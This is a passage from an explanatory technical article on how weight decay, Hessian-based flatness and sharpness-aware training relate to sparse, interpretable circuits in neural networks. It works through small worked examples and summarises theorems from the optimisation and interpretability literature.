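# Weight decay, flat minima and sparse solutions: how the geometry of the loss landscape relates to the simplicity of learned circuits

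## What are weight decay, flat minima and sparse circuits?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. Large networks usually have more weights than the examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Weight decay and flatness both affect which of these settings training reaches. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. A flat minimum is a setting that fits the examples and still fits them when the weights change slightly.

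Researchers have offered weight decay and flat minima as separate explanations for why some trained networks contain a small mechanism that a person can trace from input to output. The two explanations are easy to confuse, partly because "simple" can mean several things for a network.

### Loss, gradient descent and weight decay

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on its training examples. Plotted over all possible settings of the weights, it forms a surface, the loss landscape. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

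θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. Weight decay adds a shrinking factor:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ)

Weight decay can also be written as a penalty added to the loss. Training then minimises L(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ‖², where the parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The penalty's gradient is λ′θ, so it subtracts αλ′θ from the weights at each step. For plain SGD, this is equivalent to the shrinking rule above when λ′ = λ/α.

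They come apart for Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the pull towards zero by the same number, and weights with large gradients decay less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the division. Their optimiser, AdamW, makes the update

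θ ← θ − α·m/(√v + ε) − αλθ

where m is a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now decays at the same rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for training large language models.

Loshchilov and Hutter also proved that, for an optimiser that rescales gradients unevenly, no coefficient on the squared-weight penalty reproduces decoupled decay. In the simplified case where the rescaling is fixed, decoupled decay is equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by a factor proportional to the number by which the optimiser divides that weight's gradient. A theorem about the minima of "loss plus squared norm" therefore applies directly to SGD, but only by analogy to a language model trained with AdamW.

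In either form, the pull on a weight is proportional to the weight, so it weakens as the weight nears zero. The rule doesn't set any weight to exactly zero, and any link from weight decay to sparsity therefore needs a further argument.

### Flatness, and how to train for it

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and what the loss does nearby depends on its second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix of these. For a small change δ in the weights,

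L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. They are commonly summarized by a single number, either the largest eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue describes the worst case, where a step of length ρ in the sharpest direction raises the loss by ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. A step of the same length in a random direction raises the loss, on average, by ½ρ² times the trace divided by the number of weights.

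The trace and the largest eigenvalue can rank minima differently. Suppose one minimum has a single curvature of 10 and ninety-nine of zero, and another has a hundred curvatures of 1. The first is flatter by the trace (10 against 100), but the second is flatter by the largest eigenvalue (1 against 10). Researchers also disagree about which measure matters more for generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) treats the trace as an easy-to-compute proxy and the largest eigenvalue as more important. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, lean towards the trace, the average-case measure. Both measures also depend on the scale of the weights, even when rescaling them leaves the network's function unchanged.

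*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the Hessian for a network that fits every example exactly under squared loss. Up to a constant factor, it is the average over examples of the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. Its trace is then, with the same factor, the average squared length of that gradient, so flatness at an exact fit means that the outputs respond weakly to changes in the weights.

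Standard training does not explicitly aim for this. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, devised a method that does, known as SAM. Its target is the worst loss within a radius ρ of the current weights. Finding the true worst point would cost too much, so SAM approximates it. It computes the gradient, steps uphill along it by a distance ρ, computes the gradient again at that point, then goes back and applies this second gradient to the original weights:

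θ ← θ − α∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one, but the best test error of a WideResNet image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset fell from 2.2% to 1.6%.

SAM lowers different measures of sharpness depending on batch size, which matters when it is used as evidence about flatness. Wen and colleagues proved that, for small ρ and small learning rates, SAM lowers the Hessian's largest eigenvalue when each step uses the full training set, and its trace when each step uses a single example. Both proofs rely on the gradient aligning with the sharpest direction, which need not happen at the intermediate batch sizes used in practice. The objective of Foret and colleagues also contains a squared-weight penalty, so an experiment that credits flatness for an effect of SAM has to hold weight decay fixed.

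### Circuits, and what "simple" can mean

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network's computation. The nodes are components such as layers, or units of representation such as features, and the edges are the flow of information between them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more loosely, for any internal mechanism by which a network produces its outputs.

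A "simple" or "sparse" solution may have any of these properties:

- few non-zero weights;
- few neurons overall, counting every neuron that is ever in use;
- few active neurons per example, however many the network has in total;
- low rank, meaning that a weight matrix or a set of features uses few independent directions;
- a small circuit, meaning that few nodes and edges suffice for one particular task;
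- a short description, meaning that few bits suffice to write the network down accurately enough.

Some very small networks show how a network can have one of these properties without the others. All have one layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The first takes a positive number x and returns it, using one neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. The second does the same with a hundred neurons and every weight at 0.1, so each neuron contributes 0.01x and the total is x. The third is a lookup table with one input and one neuron for each of a hundred symbols. Each neuron's outgoing weight stores the answer for its symbol.

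| Network | Non-zero weights | Neurons | Active per example | Rank of incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hundred copies | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 200 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The hundred copies have low rank and a short description ("0.1, two hundred times"), but they are not sparse in neurons or weights. The lookup table has only one active neuron on any example, and the circuit for any one symbol is one neuron with two weights. But the table has the maximum possible rank, and if the answers are arbitrary, it has no description much shorter than the list of answers. The table only memorises, so having few active neurons per example is not evidence that a network has found a rule.

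The first two networks have the same squared-weight penalty, since the squared weights sum to 1 + 1 = 2 for the single neuron and 200 × 0.01 = 2 for the hundred copies. They are also equally flat. The squared length of the output's gradient is 2x² in both cases, and the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its trace and largest eigenvalue are the same for both networks. Anyone arguing that small norm or flatness leads to few neurons must therefore either count such copies as one neuron or appeal to something this example lacks.

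The same separations appear in real models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after every step, zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. A separate constraint left 1 activation in 4 non-zero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 easy tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and the one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed shrank the circuits further, but it also lengthened the description, because the number of bits needed to specify which weights are non-zero grows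 with the logarithm of the total number of weights.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is the most studied case of a compact mechanism that arises without forced sparsity. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with weight decay on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It soon fitted those sums perfectly but failed on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, after the paper *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to generalise. That run used no weight decay, though in other experiments in the study weight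 decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training.

The trained network that Nanda and colleagues studied turns numbers into angles at five frequencies and adds the angles. This mechanism is compact in rank, because the map from the layer's neurons to the outputs has a rank of about 10. But it uses most of the layer's 512 neurons, each of which computes a function of a single frequency.

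### The description-length argument of 1997

The idea that flat minima are simple goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). It rests on the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. As stated in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the principle is that the best model minimizes the number of bits needed to encode the model plus the number needed to encode the data once the model is known.

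A trained network's weights sit inside a box in weight space, with half-width Δᵢ along the axis of weight i, where every setting gives almost the same outputs. Someone transmitting the weights can therefore round them to any point in the box. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's code, the sender starts with the interval of values that a weight may take, cuts it in half, writes a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeats this on that half until the remaining interval fits inside the box.

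If weights may range from −30 to 30, as in their experiments, a weight with a tolerance of ±0.01 takes 12 or 13 bits. With a tolerance of ±1 it takes 5 or 6. Over the whole network the count is, up to a constant,

bits = −Σᵢ log₂ Δᵢ

which falls as the volume of the box grows. A large box is a flat minimum, so a flat minimum has a short description. A fixed limit on the training error bounds the other part of the cost, that of encoding the data. By the minimum description length principle, the flat solution should then generalise better.

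Among boxes of equal volume, the expected description is shortest when moving each weight by its own tolerance changes the outputs by the same amount. Takeishi (2026) restates the argument in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* and keeps this condition as a requirement that a minimum be equally flat for each weight.

The conclusion is about the number of bits needed to describe the weights, not the number of neurons. The more precisely a weight must be set, the more bits it needs, whether or not it is zero. A weight that can take any value in its range needs no bits, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count it as pruned whatever its value. Two hundred weights at 5 bits each take 1,000 bits, the same as fifty weights at 20 bits each.

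The number of bits does not track the trace of the Hessian either, which is the sum of the curvatures. If the loss has curvature hᵢ along weight i, tolerating a rise of t in the loss lets weight i move by Δᵢ = √(2t/hᵢ), and the number of bits grows with half the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures. Halving a curvature therefore always removes half a bit, but it lowers the trace by 50 if the curvature falls from 100 to 50 and by only 0.01 if it falls from 0.02 to 0.01. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) drops the assumption of simple curvature and relates the number of bits to the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the tolerated rise in loss shrinks.

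Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 training method, flat minimum search, directly rewards a large box, and it did produce smaller networks in their experiments. On a noisy classification task, it reduced 20 hidden neurons to one, whose incoming weight was 30 or −30, the largest size allowed. In a second experiment, on a recurrent network, connections with a weight of −30 switched off one of two hidden neurons, a result they contrast with the behaviour of weight decay. Large weights can make a minimum flatter here because the neurons were sigmoid units, whose output hardly changes once the input is large.

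In a stock-market test, the method removed an average of 24 weights and 4 neurons, while a form of weight decay whose penalty levels off for large weights removed 22 and 4. The networks had at most a few dozen neurons, and the pruning result applies only to this method, so it does not show that every flat minimum has few neurons.

### Three claims to test

The weights of ±30 are a warning against treating small norm and flatness as one property. If flat minima were sparse and weight decay led to flat minima, then weight decay would favour sparsity by way of flatness. But it could also do so directly, through the norm, with flatness playing no part. Evidence that weight decay makes networks sparser therefore leaves open whether flatness had anything to do with it. That makes three claims, each in need of its own evidence and its own statement of which sparsity and which flatness it means:

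1. Weight decay favours sparse solutions: among the settings that fit the data, those with a small parameter norm have few neurons, few non-zero weights or low rank.
2. Flat minima are sparse: where the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small, few neurons are active or the circuit is small.
3. Weight decay leads to flat minima: stronger decay during training ends in regions of lower curvature.

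## Why does penalising squared weights produce sparse solutions?

Penalising the squared weights of a neural network can produce minimisers in which many neurons are switched off, because the network multiplies weights together and a squared penalty on two factors acts like an absolute-value penalty on their product. Statisticians use an absolute-value penalty to remove coefficients from a linear regression, a method called the lasso. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients, shrinks them all but sets none to zero.

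### Two weights, fitted directly and as products

Suppose two adjustable numbers, b₁ and b₂, must satisfy 2b₁ + b₂ = 2. Of the infinitely many pairs that do, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest penalty b₁² + b₂², at 0.8, whereas (1, 0) has a penalty of 1. Squaring penalises one large number more than two smaller ones, so the ridge solution uses both.

Now write each number as a product, b₁ = u₁v₁ and b₂ = u₂v₂, and penalise the sum of the four squared factors. Since (|u| − |v|)² is never negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality when the two factors have the same size. The lowest possible penalty for a given pair is therefore 2|b₁| + 2|b₂|. That is 2.4 for (0.8, 0.4), 4 for (0, 2) and 2 for (1, 0), which is the minimum. (The flattest fit, by the trace of the Hessian, is (0, 2).)

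Following the training step by step shows where the zero comes from. Let r = 2 − 2b₁ − b₂ be the remaining error, and let training minimise r²/2 plus λ′/2 times the sum of squares. When training adjusts b₂ directly, the data push it up with force r and the penalty pulls it down with force λ′b₂. The pull fades as b₂ shrinks, so the two forces balance at some b₂ above zero. When training adjusts the factors instead, and the two factors of each product are equal and positive, very small steps give

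rate of change of b₁ = 2b₁(2r − λ′)

rate of change of b₂ = 2b₂(r − λ′)

The push from the data now shrinks along with the weight, just as the pull does, so a weight grows only if the push per unit of weight exceeds the fixed threshold λ′. The first number settles where r = λ′/2. At that error, the push on b₂ is half of what is needed to maintain it, so b₂ decays towards zero. The end point is (1 − λ′/4, 0), which approaches (1, 0) as the penalty weakens.

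### The same argument for a neuron

A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·max(0, w·x) to the output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves this function unchanged, because a ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input. The penalty does change, to

½(c²‖w‖² + v²/c²)

This is smallest when c² = |v|/‖w‖, where it equals ‖w‖|v|. At a minimum of the penalised loss, then, the input and output weights of every such neuron have equal length. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call this the neural balance theorem. Summed over all neurons k, the squared penalty becomes

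Σₖ ‖wₖ‖|vₖ|

If each wₖ is rescaled to length 1, the penalty becomes Σₖ |vₖ|, a lasso on the output weights. With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of output weights, and the length of that vector replaces |vₖ|. Parhi and Nowak date an early version of the result to 1998, though it became well known only after it was rediscovered in 2015.

The penalty can remove whole neurons, but it doesn't favour few non-zero input weights in the neurons that survive, because it depends only on the length of each neuron's input weight vector. The argument also requires an activation function that scales like the ReLU, which rules out sigmoid units and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use. For a product of two weight matrices, the same argument gives a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which favours low rank.

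The product penalty can favour one neuron over another that does something different, as it did with b₁ and b₂, but it is still the same however many weaker copies a neuron is split into, whether one or a hundred. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, therefore measure sparsity by the smallest number of neurons that could represent the learned function.

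### What the theorems guarantee

The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is a line with bends in it. Each neuron adds one bend, where the slope changes by |v||w|. If training penalises the weights but not the biases (the constants that set where each neuron switches on), the penalty is the sum of these slope changes. Parhi and Nowak describe a theorem about all functions whose total slope change is finite, including those that a network cannot represent. Among these functions, a ReLU network with fewer neurons than training examples, plus an unpenalised straight-line term, can always achieve the best trade-off between loss and total slope change. A similar theorem holds for many inputs, with a more complicated measure of bending.

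The theorem guarantees that a sparse minimiser exists, but there may be others. Suppose the data require the slope to rise from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, with no data points in between. One bend of size 1 at x = 0 does this, and so do two bends of size ½ at −1 and 1. Both give the same function outside the gap, and in both cases the bend sizes add up to 1. The same is true of any number of smaller bends spread symmetrically over the gap.

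Penalising the biases breaks this tie. Boursier and Flammarion proved that a bend of size a at position x then adds a√(1 + x²) to the penalty. The single bend at 0 still adds 1, but the pair at −1 and 1 now adds √2, about 1.41. For one-dimensional inputs, one hidden layer and a free straight-line term, they proved that exactly one function fits the data with the smallest possible penalty. That function has the fewest possible bends if the data contain no run of six or more points along which the line joining them keeps curving the same way. For data with such a run, they give a counterexample in which the function with the smallest penalty is not among the sparsest.

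They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small dataset. With the biases penalised, the learned function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. Without that penalty, the bends were scattered. Even when the function is sparse, many of the 200 neurons may stay active, aligned along a few shared directions. When training started from small weights, both versions gave sparse functions, so penalising the biases doesn't always determine whether the solution is sparse. In practice, training set-ups differ in whether they decay the biases.

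For deep networks the guarantees are weaker. The balance theorem still applies to every ReLU neuron, so the penalty still contains a lasso-like sum over the hidden layers. Parhi and Nowak report that, for a variant of weight decay, there is an optimal deep network with skip connections, low-rank weight matrices and at most N² neurons per layer, where N is the number of training examples. With a thousand examples, that bound allows a million neurons per layer, so it does not imply a circuit that anyone could read.

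### More factors, stronger sparsity

Multiplying more than two weights together strengthens the preference for sparse solutions. If b is a product of K factors, the smallest possible sum of their squares is K|b|^(2/K). Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, use this to turn weight decay into an ℓᵖ penalty, a sum of terms |b|ᵖ, with p = 2/K. This penalty is the lasso when K = 2 and a sum of square roots, √|b|, when K = 4.

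An exponent below 1 also means that splitting one contribution into many smaller copies increases the penalty. With square roots, one contribution of 1 has a penalty of 1, while a hundred contributions of 0.01 have a total penalty of 100 × 0.1 = 10. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) proves a version of this for ReLU networks made of many separate L-layer subnetworks whose outputs are added up. Weight decay on such a network is equivalent to an ℓᵖ penalty with p = 2/L on the subnetworks' contributions, so it pushes deeper networks towards using fewer subnetworks. The theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which neurons share their layers.

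Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, put the exponent directly into the penalty. A path runs from an input through one neuron to the output, and its weight is the product of the two weights along it. Their ℓᵖ path norm sums the absolute values of the path weights, each raised to the power p, and treats the bias as an extra input when there are several inputs. They proved that every dataset has a threshold p* such that, for any p below it, every network that fits the data with minimal path norm is a sparsest one-hidden-layer ReLU network that fits the data. "Sparsest" means having the fewest neurons when there is one input, and the fewest non-zero input weights and biases among the active neurons when there are several.

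The result needs no special assumptions about the data, but p* depends on the data, and the only known way to find it takes exponential computation. With one input, weight decay corresponds to p = 1, for which the minimisers can have arbitrarily many neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem is therefore better read as showing what ordinary weight decay lacks in a one-hidden-layer network. In their experiments on two synthetic datasets, networks trained with the path norm became much sparser than networks trained with AdamW's weight decay, and did so much earlier. With p = 0.4, the network found the sparsest solution on the one-input dataset.

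### Does training find the sparse minimiser?

All these theorems describe the minimum of a penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *PathProx* that ordinary training with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that the theory allows. They compared ordinary training with their own algorithm, PathProx, which works on the product form of the penalty. After each gradient step, PathProx rescales every neuron's input weight vector to length 1 and shortens its output weight vector by a fixed amount, or sets the output vector to zero if it is already shorter than that amount.

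In VGG19, an image classifier whose channels play the role of neurons, weight decay left 100% of the channels active. PathProx left 48% active on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 44% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with slightly higher accuracy on both. But in two smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits, PathProx also kept at least 98% of the neurons. In a separate test on digits, Yang and colleagues deleted every neuron whose product ‖w‖‖v‖ had fallen below 0.00001. At least 64% of the neurons remained active at every weight decay setting they tried.

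The speedup seems to come from the thresholding step. When Yang and colleagues ran SGD directly on the product penalty, it lowered the objective no faster than SGD with ordinary weight decay.

The two-weight example suggests why ordinary training is so slow. Near the end of training, b₂ shrinks at the rate λ′b₂. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ′ = 0.0001, b₂ takes about a million steps to fall to 37% of its value, and it never reaches exactly zero. The digit experiment used at most 30,000 training steps before pruning, with penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01. Training may therefore be heading towards the sparse minimiser, but most runs stop long before they reach it.

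*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes the same delay in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and large starting weights. The network fits the data quickly, but its neurons turn towards a small number of shared directions only as training continues with weight decay. They end up with more directions than the target function needs, so the result is compact but not the sparsest possible. Networks that start from small weights also condense, even without weight decay.

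That last observation matters for claim 1 because it means a sparse network is not in itself evidence that weight decay made it sparse. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) finds that, in one regression problem with small starting weights, training with weight decay usually ends at a saddle point of the penalised loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. The network has neurons stuck at zero, and using them could lower the norm without raising the error, so this sparsity cannot come from having minimised the norm.

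*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) explains why the starting point matters. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay, the difference u² − v² between the squares of a product's two factors never changes. If that difference is small, training tends towards the lasso solution even without a penalty, and if it is large, towards the ridge solution. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, so the influence of the starting point fades. The effect of weight decay may continue after it is switched off. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) finds lasting effects on the geometry of training and reports that switching weight decay off partway through can improve generalisation.

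Xu and colleagues prove that weight decay can be necessary for sparsity when the starting weights are large. Their basic example is a quadratic loss that depends on only R of d coordinates, where each coordinate is a product of several factors. The loss has no slope along the other d − R coordinates, so gradient descent alone leaves them at their starting values, while adding weight decay sends them to zero. The general theorem makes the strong assumptions that the loss is lowest when every coordinate is zero, that all updates stay within a fixed R-dimensional subspace, and that gradient descent takes small steps and converges. It shows that weight decay removes weights that the data don't determine. An explanation of compact circuits would need to show that weight decay favours the smaller of two mechanisms that both fit the data, which the theorem does not do.

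### What Adam and decoupled decay change

The lasso effect relied on the gradient of the data loss shrinking along with the weight, and Adam largely removes that shrinkage by rescaling each gradient. A common simplification treats Adam as sign descent, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The effect of weight decay then depends on whether it is added to the gradient before the rescaling or applied directly to the weights.

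If the penalty is part of the loss, the sign step uses the combined gradient of the error and the penalty. In the two-weight example, this gradient pushes the factors of b₂ towards zero once the error is small, and they now move at a constant speed instead of slowing down. The result is again close to (1, 0), and training reaches it sooner.

With decoupled decay, as in AdamW, the sign step depends only on the gradient of the data loss. If all four factors start positive, each step moves them by the same amount in the same direction and then shrinks them by the same proportion, so they converge to a common value. The only fit with four equal factors is b₁ = b₂ = ⅔, which is further from sparse than the ridge solution.

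Jacobs and colleagues derived a general rule that, for balanced factors, sign descent with decoupled decay corresponds to a penalty of |b|^(1 + 1/K) on a product b of K factors. With two factors the exponent is 3/2, and the penalty's pull fades near zero, as in ridge regression. The penalty approaches the lasso only as K goes to infinity. Plain gradient descent with two factors gives the lasso penalty, whether or not the decay is decoupled. Xu and colleagues find the same exponent, 1 + 1/K, for their own adaptive update, which cancels the shrinking of the gradient near zero.

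To test the prediction, Jacobs and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with each weight written as a product of 2 or 10 factors. They tracked sparsity indirectly, using the sum of the absolute weights rather than a count of zeros. AdamW encouraged sparsity only with many factors and strong weight decay.

Adaptive steps also prevent some unwanted zeros. In an example from Xu and colleagues, x is the Kth power of a weight y, with K odd. The target for x is 1, and y starts at −1. The gradient contains the factor y^(K−1), which vanishes at zero, so gradient descent with small steps never moves y past zero. An adaptive update that removes this factor lets x reach 1. A network trained with plain gradient descent may therefore be sparse partly because useful weights got stuck at zero.

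*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, AdamW's weight decay limits the size of each weight rather than penalising its square. The proof assumes that each step uses the full training set, that the learning rate never rises and its sum over all steps is infinite, and that AdamW averages squared gradients over at least as long a period as gradients. If the weights then converge, they converge to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with no weight larger in magnitude than 1/λ. At the λ = 0.1 typical of large language models, the limit is 10. In the two-weight example, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (⅔, ⅔) all have factors well below 10, so the limit gives no reason to prefer the sparse one. The lasso derivation therefore does not carry over to language models trained with AdamW, and the case that weight decay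 favours sparsity in them must rest on measurements of trained networks.

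## Why would a flat minimum have few active neurons?

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on an example adds nothing to the curvature of the loss on that example, while an active neuron usually adds something. Silencing neurons can therefore make the loss flatter, but so can reducing how much each active neuron adds, which makes it hard to infer sparsity from flatness.

### What each neuron adds to the curvature

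Take half the squared error on one example, ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output and y the target. Its second derivative with respect to a single weight θⱼ is

(∂f/∂θⱼ)² + (f − y)·∂²f/∂θⱼ²

The second term vanishes when the network fits the example exactly. Summing over all weights and averaging over n examples then gives

trace of H = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) bounds the error from dropping the second-derivative term when the fit is inexact. If every output is within ε of its target, the error is at most ε times the number of weights times a bound on the second derivatives of f. This guarantee is weak for a large network. In a plain feed-forward ReLU network, however, the term is zero because the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight.

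Now take one hidden layer, without biases. A neuron with input weights w and output weight v has the activation a = max(0, w·x) and contributes va to the output. If it is active, the derivative of f is a with respect to v, and vx with respect to w. The neuron therefore adds

a² + v²‖x‖²

to the squared gradient on that example. If it is silent, both derivatives are zero and it adds nothing.

The trace is thus a weighted count of active neurons. Each active neuron adds at least 2‖x‖|va|, which is proportional to the size of its contribution to the output. Two neurons that contribute +5 and −4 on an example have a minimum trace nine times that of one neuron that contributes +1, although their combined output is the same. But a hundred weak copies of a neuron have the same trace as the single neuron. So flatness discourages neurons that cancel each other out, but it doesn't discourage copies.

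A network with few active neurons per example can also memorise its training data at a flat minimum. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves this by constructing a lookup table that fits any bounded targets on n distinct points on a sphere. The network needs at most n neurons, each active on just one training example. If no target is larger than D, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. Each neuron affects the loss on only one example, so averaging over the training set divides its curvature by n.

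### The two-weight example, judged by flatness

In the two-weight example, training fits one data point, x = (2, 1) with y = 2, using b₁ = u₁v₁ and b₂ = u₂v₂. The output is 2u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, so the trace at an exact fit is

4(u₁² + v₁²) + (u₂² + v₂²)

For given b₁ and b₂, this is lowest when the two factors of each product have the same size, which gives 8|b₁| + 2|b₂|. The squared norm at that point is 2|b₁| + 2|b₂|.

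| Fit (b₁, b₂) | Lowest squared norm | Lowest trace |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The flattest fit is (0, 2), while weight decay leads to (1, 0). Both are sparse, but they use different inputs. A small weight on the larger input is enough to produce the output, so weight decay leads to the fit that uses it. But a large input also magnifies any error in its weight, so the flattest fit uses the smaller input. With a single data point the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so ranking the fits by their largest eigenvalue also gives (0, 2) as the flattest.

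The disagreement disappears if both inputs have the same scale. With many examples, the trace multiplies each u² + v² by the mean square of the corresponding input. When these mean squares are all equal, the trace is a constant times the squared norm, so the flattest fit also has the smallest norm. Researchers often standardise inputs this way before training. We could not tell from an experiment on such data with this kind of model whether small norm or flatness caused a sparse solution.

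### Deeper linear networks

The agreement depends on each product having exactly two factors. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue and begin with a chain of K weights whose product is b. Its Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, so the trace is the same number. The flattest chain has K weights of equal size, and for half the squared error its sharpness is

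K·x²·|b|^(2 − 2/K)

Weight decay's penalty on the same chain is K|b|^(2/K), which favours sparsity more strongly as K grows. The exponent for flatness instead rises with K, from 1 for two factors, as in the lasso, towards 2, as in ridge regression.

Suppose two inputs are both 1, the target is 2, and each coefficient b is a product of four weights. The sparse fit (2, 0) has a squared weight norm of about 5.7 and a Hessian trace of about 11.3. For the even fit (1, 1), both are 8. Weight decay therefore favors the sparse fit, even though the even fit is flatter. In this small model, the claim that flat minima are sparse is false once the products have more than two factors.

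Most of Mulayoff and Michaeli's theorems are about networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, with no activation function. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and hidden layers wide enough to represent any linear map. The data then determine a single function that the network computes at every minimum, so flat minima differ from sharp ones only in how that function is divided among the layers.

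At the flattest minima, the signal that the whole network amplifies most passes through the layers separately from other signals. If a six-layer network amplifies this signal by a factor of 64, each layer doubles it and outputs it in exactly the direction that the next layer amplifies without mixing it with other signals. Up to any given layer, the network amplifies no other signal more than √6 times as much as this one.

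A dedicated path from input to output is like a circuit made of directions rather than individual neurons. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, and undoing the rotation in the next layer, can spread the path over every neuron in the layer without changing the function or the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

Mulayoff and Michaeli also trained six-layer ReLU networks to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. They compared minima whose largest eigenvalues differed by a factor of about six. The amplification up to each layer was much more moderate at the flatter minima, as the theory for linear networks predicts. They did not compare the coupling between layers.

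### An exact formula for active neurons in a transformer

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), with MLP blocks, which process each token separately through one hidden layer of neurons. In transformers with ReLU neurons, most of the neurons in these blocks are inactive (they output zero) on any given token, although the training objective has no term that rewards this. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula that relates the number of active neurons to a version of flatness.

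Transformers usually train on cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Differentiating ℓ twice and taking the trace gives

trace of ∇²ℓ = ‖∇ℓ‖² − (trace of ∇²p)/p

Peng and colleagues move the last term to the left-hand side and average over the training examples. They call the result the augmented flatness. It equals the squared length of the gradient of each example's loss, averaged over the examples. As with the trace, lower values count as flatter.

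The augmented flatness can differ greatly from the ordinary trace. For a two-class network, if we ignore the second derivatives of the log-odds, the trace on one example is p(1 − p)‖g‖² and the augmented flatness is (1 − p)²‖g‖², where p is the probability the network gives the right class and g is the gradient of that class's log-odds. The two are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, the trace is 0.0099‖g‖² and the augmented flatness is 0.0001‖g‖², so the example is about a hundred times flatter by the augmented measure.

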